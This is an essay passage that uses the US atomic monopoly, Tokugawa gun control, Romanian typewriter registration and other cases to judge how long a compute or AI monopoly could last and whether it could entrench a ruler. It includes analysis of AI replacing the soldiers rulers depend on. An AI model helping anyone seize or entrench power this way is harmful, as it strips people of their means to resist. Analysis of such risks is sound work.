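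The United States had few bombs for most of its atomic monopoly. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 6 in 1945, 11 in 1946, 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. Other counts are lower. In April 1947, the country probably had parts for only seven bombs, none fully assembled. Two years later, a military committee reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, but the United States still had too few to win a war with them alone.

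Some American officers and public figures wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, or to threaten an attack to win concessions. Truman's government rejected preventive war. NSC-68, a policy paper from April 1950, argued that an atomic attack probably wouldn't make the Soviets surrender, that their army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The Soviets already had the bomb by then, but the military argument against attacking had been even stronger during the American monopoly, when the United States had fewer bombs.

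Threats were also of limited use. The American atomic monopoly did not stop the Soviets from blockading West Berlin in June 1948, and the Western powers kept the city alive by flying in food and coal. Some officials, however, believed that the atomic threat had helped contain the crisis.

A more ruthless government might have ignored the moral objection and attacked once it had enough bombs. The American atomic monopoly is therefore weaker evidence about a ruler who is willing to use force and whose advantage grows faster. It is also mainly evidence about power over other countries. At home, the monopoly did not prevent Truman's party from losing control of Congress in 1946.

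The United States remained far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons after 1949. The historian Marc Trachtenberg describes this lead as a "wasting asset", because it would lose much of its value once the Soviets could devastate American cities, even if the United States still had more bombs. In Trachtenberg's account, senior officials seriously discussed whether to force a confrontation before that happened, and American policy became bolder as the country rearmed. Some of these officials considered starting a war, but the United States never did.

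The American nuclear stockpile kept growing long after the monopoly had ended, peaking at 31,255 weapons in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. By then the Soviets had more than enough weapons to retaliate, so thousands of extra American ones gave the United States little more power over them. A lead in AI could lose its value in the same way if a rival could still deter an attack.

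### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

In 1588, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was unifying Japan after more than a century of war, ordered farmers to surrender their swords, bows, spears and guns. The Tokugawa family ruled Japan from 1603 to 1867, and after the Shimabara Rebellion of 1637–38 it fought no major battle for more than two centuries. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued in a 1979 book that Japan became almost entirely free of guns after the rebellion. If this were true, it would show that a government could keep a decisive weapon from a whole society for over 200 years.

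Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians reject Perrin's account. They find that Hideyoshi's order was mainly meant to stop farmers from carrying swords and so mark out the warriors as a separate class. Farmers kept many of their guns and used them to hunt and to protect crops from animals. In 1687, farmers in one domain (a local lord's territory) had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. In 1745, a group of mountain villages with 955 households had 436 guns.

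Even the rebellion did not lead to lasting disarmament. One lord confiscated 324 guns from surviving rebels in his territory, but his successor returned the guns in 1639. In parts of another domain, farmers owned a third more guns in 1641 than in 1634.

The Japanese government did limit guns. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, from the Japanese ministry MLIT, describes tight restrictions on making and owning them. In Enomoto's account, restrictions on how people used guns mattered more. Villages registered guns and decided who could be trusted with one. A 1610 order threatened to wipe out any village whose people used weapons in a dispute over land or water.

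The corrected history changes what the case implies for compute, because in the historians' account the long peace lasted even though ordinary people had thousands of guns. Perrin had attributed the peace to the removal of guns. Enomoto attributes the restraint to courts that settled disputes, harsh punishments for private violence, and lords who protected villages so that farmers had less need to defend themselves. Lords and farmers also had an informal understanding not to shoot at each other, and a lord who broke it risked losing his legitimacy.

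Japan's isolation also protected the regime, because no foreign power with better weapons was trying to overthrow it. This changed in 1853, when the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate (the Tokugawa government) gave in, which damaged its authority. Domains that opposed it bought modern Western rifles and helped overthrow it in 1867 and 1868.

Japan's isolation is the part of the Tokugawa case that most supports the claim. The shogunate could limit weapons at home, but it couldn't stop Europe and America from developing better ones. A government with a worldwide compute monopoly might prevent such outside rivals from appearing, but it would still need something like the courts, lords and class order that kept the Tokugawa in power.

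### Typewriters and copiers in Romania

Romania's communist government first ordered owners to register typewriters and copying machines in July 1950. According to an unevaluated CIA intelligence report, *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring Owners of Typewriters* (1950), the government wanted to take the machines away from people it didn't trust, and hoped to stop clandestine leaflets, calls for sabotage and insulting letters to officials.

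A stricter decree on typewriters took effect in Romania on April 28, 1983, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. Each typewriter prints letters with small irregularities, so police with a sample from every machine could try to trace a leaflet to its owner. In *Birth and Death in Romania* (1986), an article smuggled abroad and printed anonymously, the sociologist Pavel Câmpeanu reported that owners had to bring their machines to the police every year to show that nobody had altered the keys. The Associated Press's *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014) says that shops did not sell typewriters and that owners had to explain why they needed one.

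These controls probably helped suppress independent publishing. Underground texts never became as common in Romania as in other communist countries, according to Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* (2016). But Câmpeanu wrote that almost every workplace also had a secret police officer with a permanent desk, so it is hard to tell how much difference the typewriter decree made by itself.

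The government also couldn't control typewriters in other countries. Borbély Ernő, a philosophy teacher who tried to start an opposition group, got banned texts from Hungary, Austria and France. His group planned to send its own writing to Western radio stations, which would broadcast it back to Romania. In 1989, former senior officials published a protest letter in the West, and one of them gave an interview to Voice of America, as The Press' *Cold shoulder for Romania’s harsh regime* (1989) reported.

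Romanians knew from daily life, without reading leaflets, that conditions were bad. Câmpeanu described people in cities spending three to four hours a day shopping for food, and said the heating was almost completely cut off in winter, at 20 degrees below zero. In December 1989, protests spread from Timișoara to the capital, where a crowd turned against the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu during a speech on live state television. The army changed sides, and a firing squad executed Ceaușescu on December 25. Communist governments in neighboring countries had already fallen that autumn, and the Soviet Union had not intervened to save them.

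Czechoslovakia also banned private duplicating machines, but underground texts circulated there fairly widely. Its communist government lost power only a few weeks before Romania's. Two countries are too few to measure the effect of typewriter control, but Romania's tighter controls clearly did not save the regime once the army had abandoned it.

### Where compute differs

A gun or a typewriter can remain useful for decades, so a government that wants to control either has to find the ones people already own. AI chips wear out, and existing ones quickly become a small share of the world's total. A monopolist could therefore focus on controlling new production and wait for everyone else's chips to matter less. But it would have to keep its own factories running, whereas the Tokugawa could leave their guns in storage.

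An AI model is easier to copy than a nuclear bomb. Soviet spies could steal a bomb design, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors, produce plutonium and assemble the weapon. Someone who steals an AI model can use it as soon as they load it onto suitable chips. In this respect, models resemble the banned texts that came into Romania from abroad, and chips resemble the typewriters people needed to reproduce those texts.

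Compute may also help its owner make better use of compute. Atomic bombs and guns did not help their owners design better ones. In the tipping-point equation for a lead in AI, the feedback would have been close to zero in all three historical cases, so nothing offset the effects of copying and independent discovery. If AI greatly speeds up its own improvement, and the leader gains more from this than its rivals do, the four-year atomic monopoly will be a poor guide to how long a compute monopoly could last.

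None of the three technologies replaced the people who enforced a ruler's orders. American bombs needed crews, Japanese lords needed warriors, and Ceaușescu needed soldiers who would keep shooting at protesters. AI and robots might eventually do this work, which would free rulers from the dependence on soldiers that brought down Ceaușescu.

### Controls that lasted

All three monopolies ended, but three cases are too few to show that every such monopoly will. If 60% of them became permanent, for example, three picked at random would still all end about 6% of the time (0.4³). The sample is also biased, because these three are famous partly for their dramatic endings, and a list of monopolies that ended excludes any that did not.

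Some controls over weapons have lasted much longer than the American atomic monopoly. The Byzantine Empire began using Greek fire, a liquid that burned on water, in the 670s. It guarded the recipe so well that nobody knows it exactly today. In 812, Bulgarian forces captured some of the liquid and 36 devices for spraying it, but apparently never managed to use them. The secret helped the empire survive attacks by sea, but it did little to protect individual emperors, many of whom lost their thrones in coups.

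Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than people feared. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because of treaties, inspections and controls on the materials. Denying countries the weapons could work better against many less determined countries than Kennedy expected, though American analysts in 1948 had overestimated how long it would hold back one determined rival. Still, with nine nuclear powers, several of them enemies, no country is close to a monopoly.

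Japan eventually disarmed its civilians under American occupation. Enomoto reports that by March 1946 the authorities had collected nearly 900,000 Japanese swords and 400,000 rifles, with police inspecting households and foreign troops carrying out some searches. Japan still bans most private guns 80 years later. This shows that a government can keep a dangerous technology away from most people for generations, although in Japan a victorious foreign army had to begin the process. Disarmament did not make any particular government permanent, since Japanese voters have removed the ruling party more than once.

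North Korea better supports the view that control over communications can keep a ruler in power. Its government has long required radios to receive only state stations, and it allows very few people to use the internet. The Kim family still rules, but it also uses other methods to stay in power.
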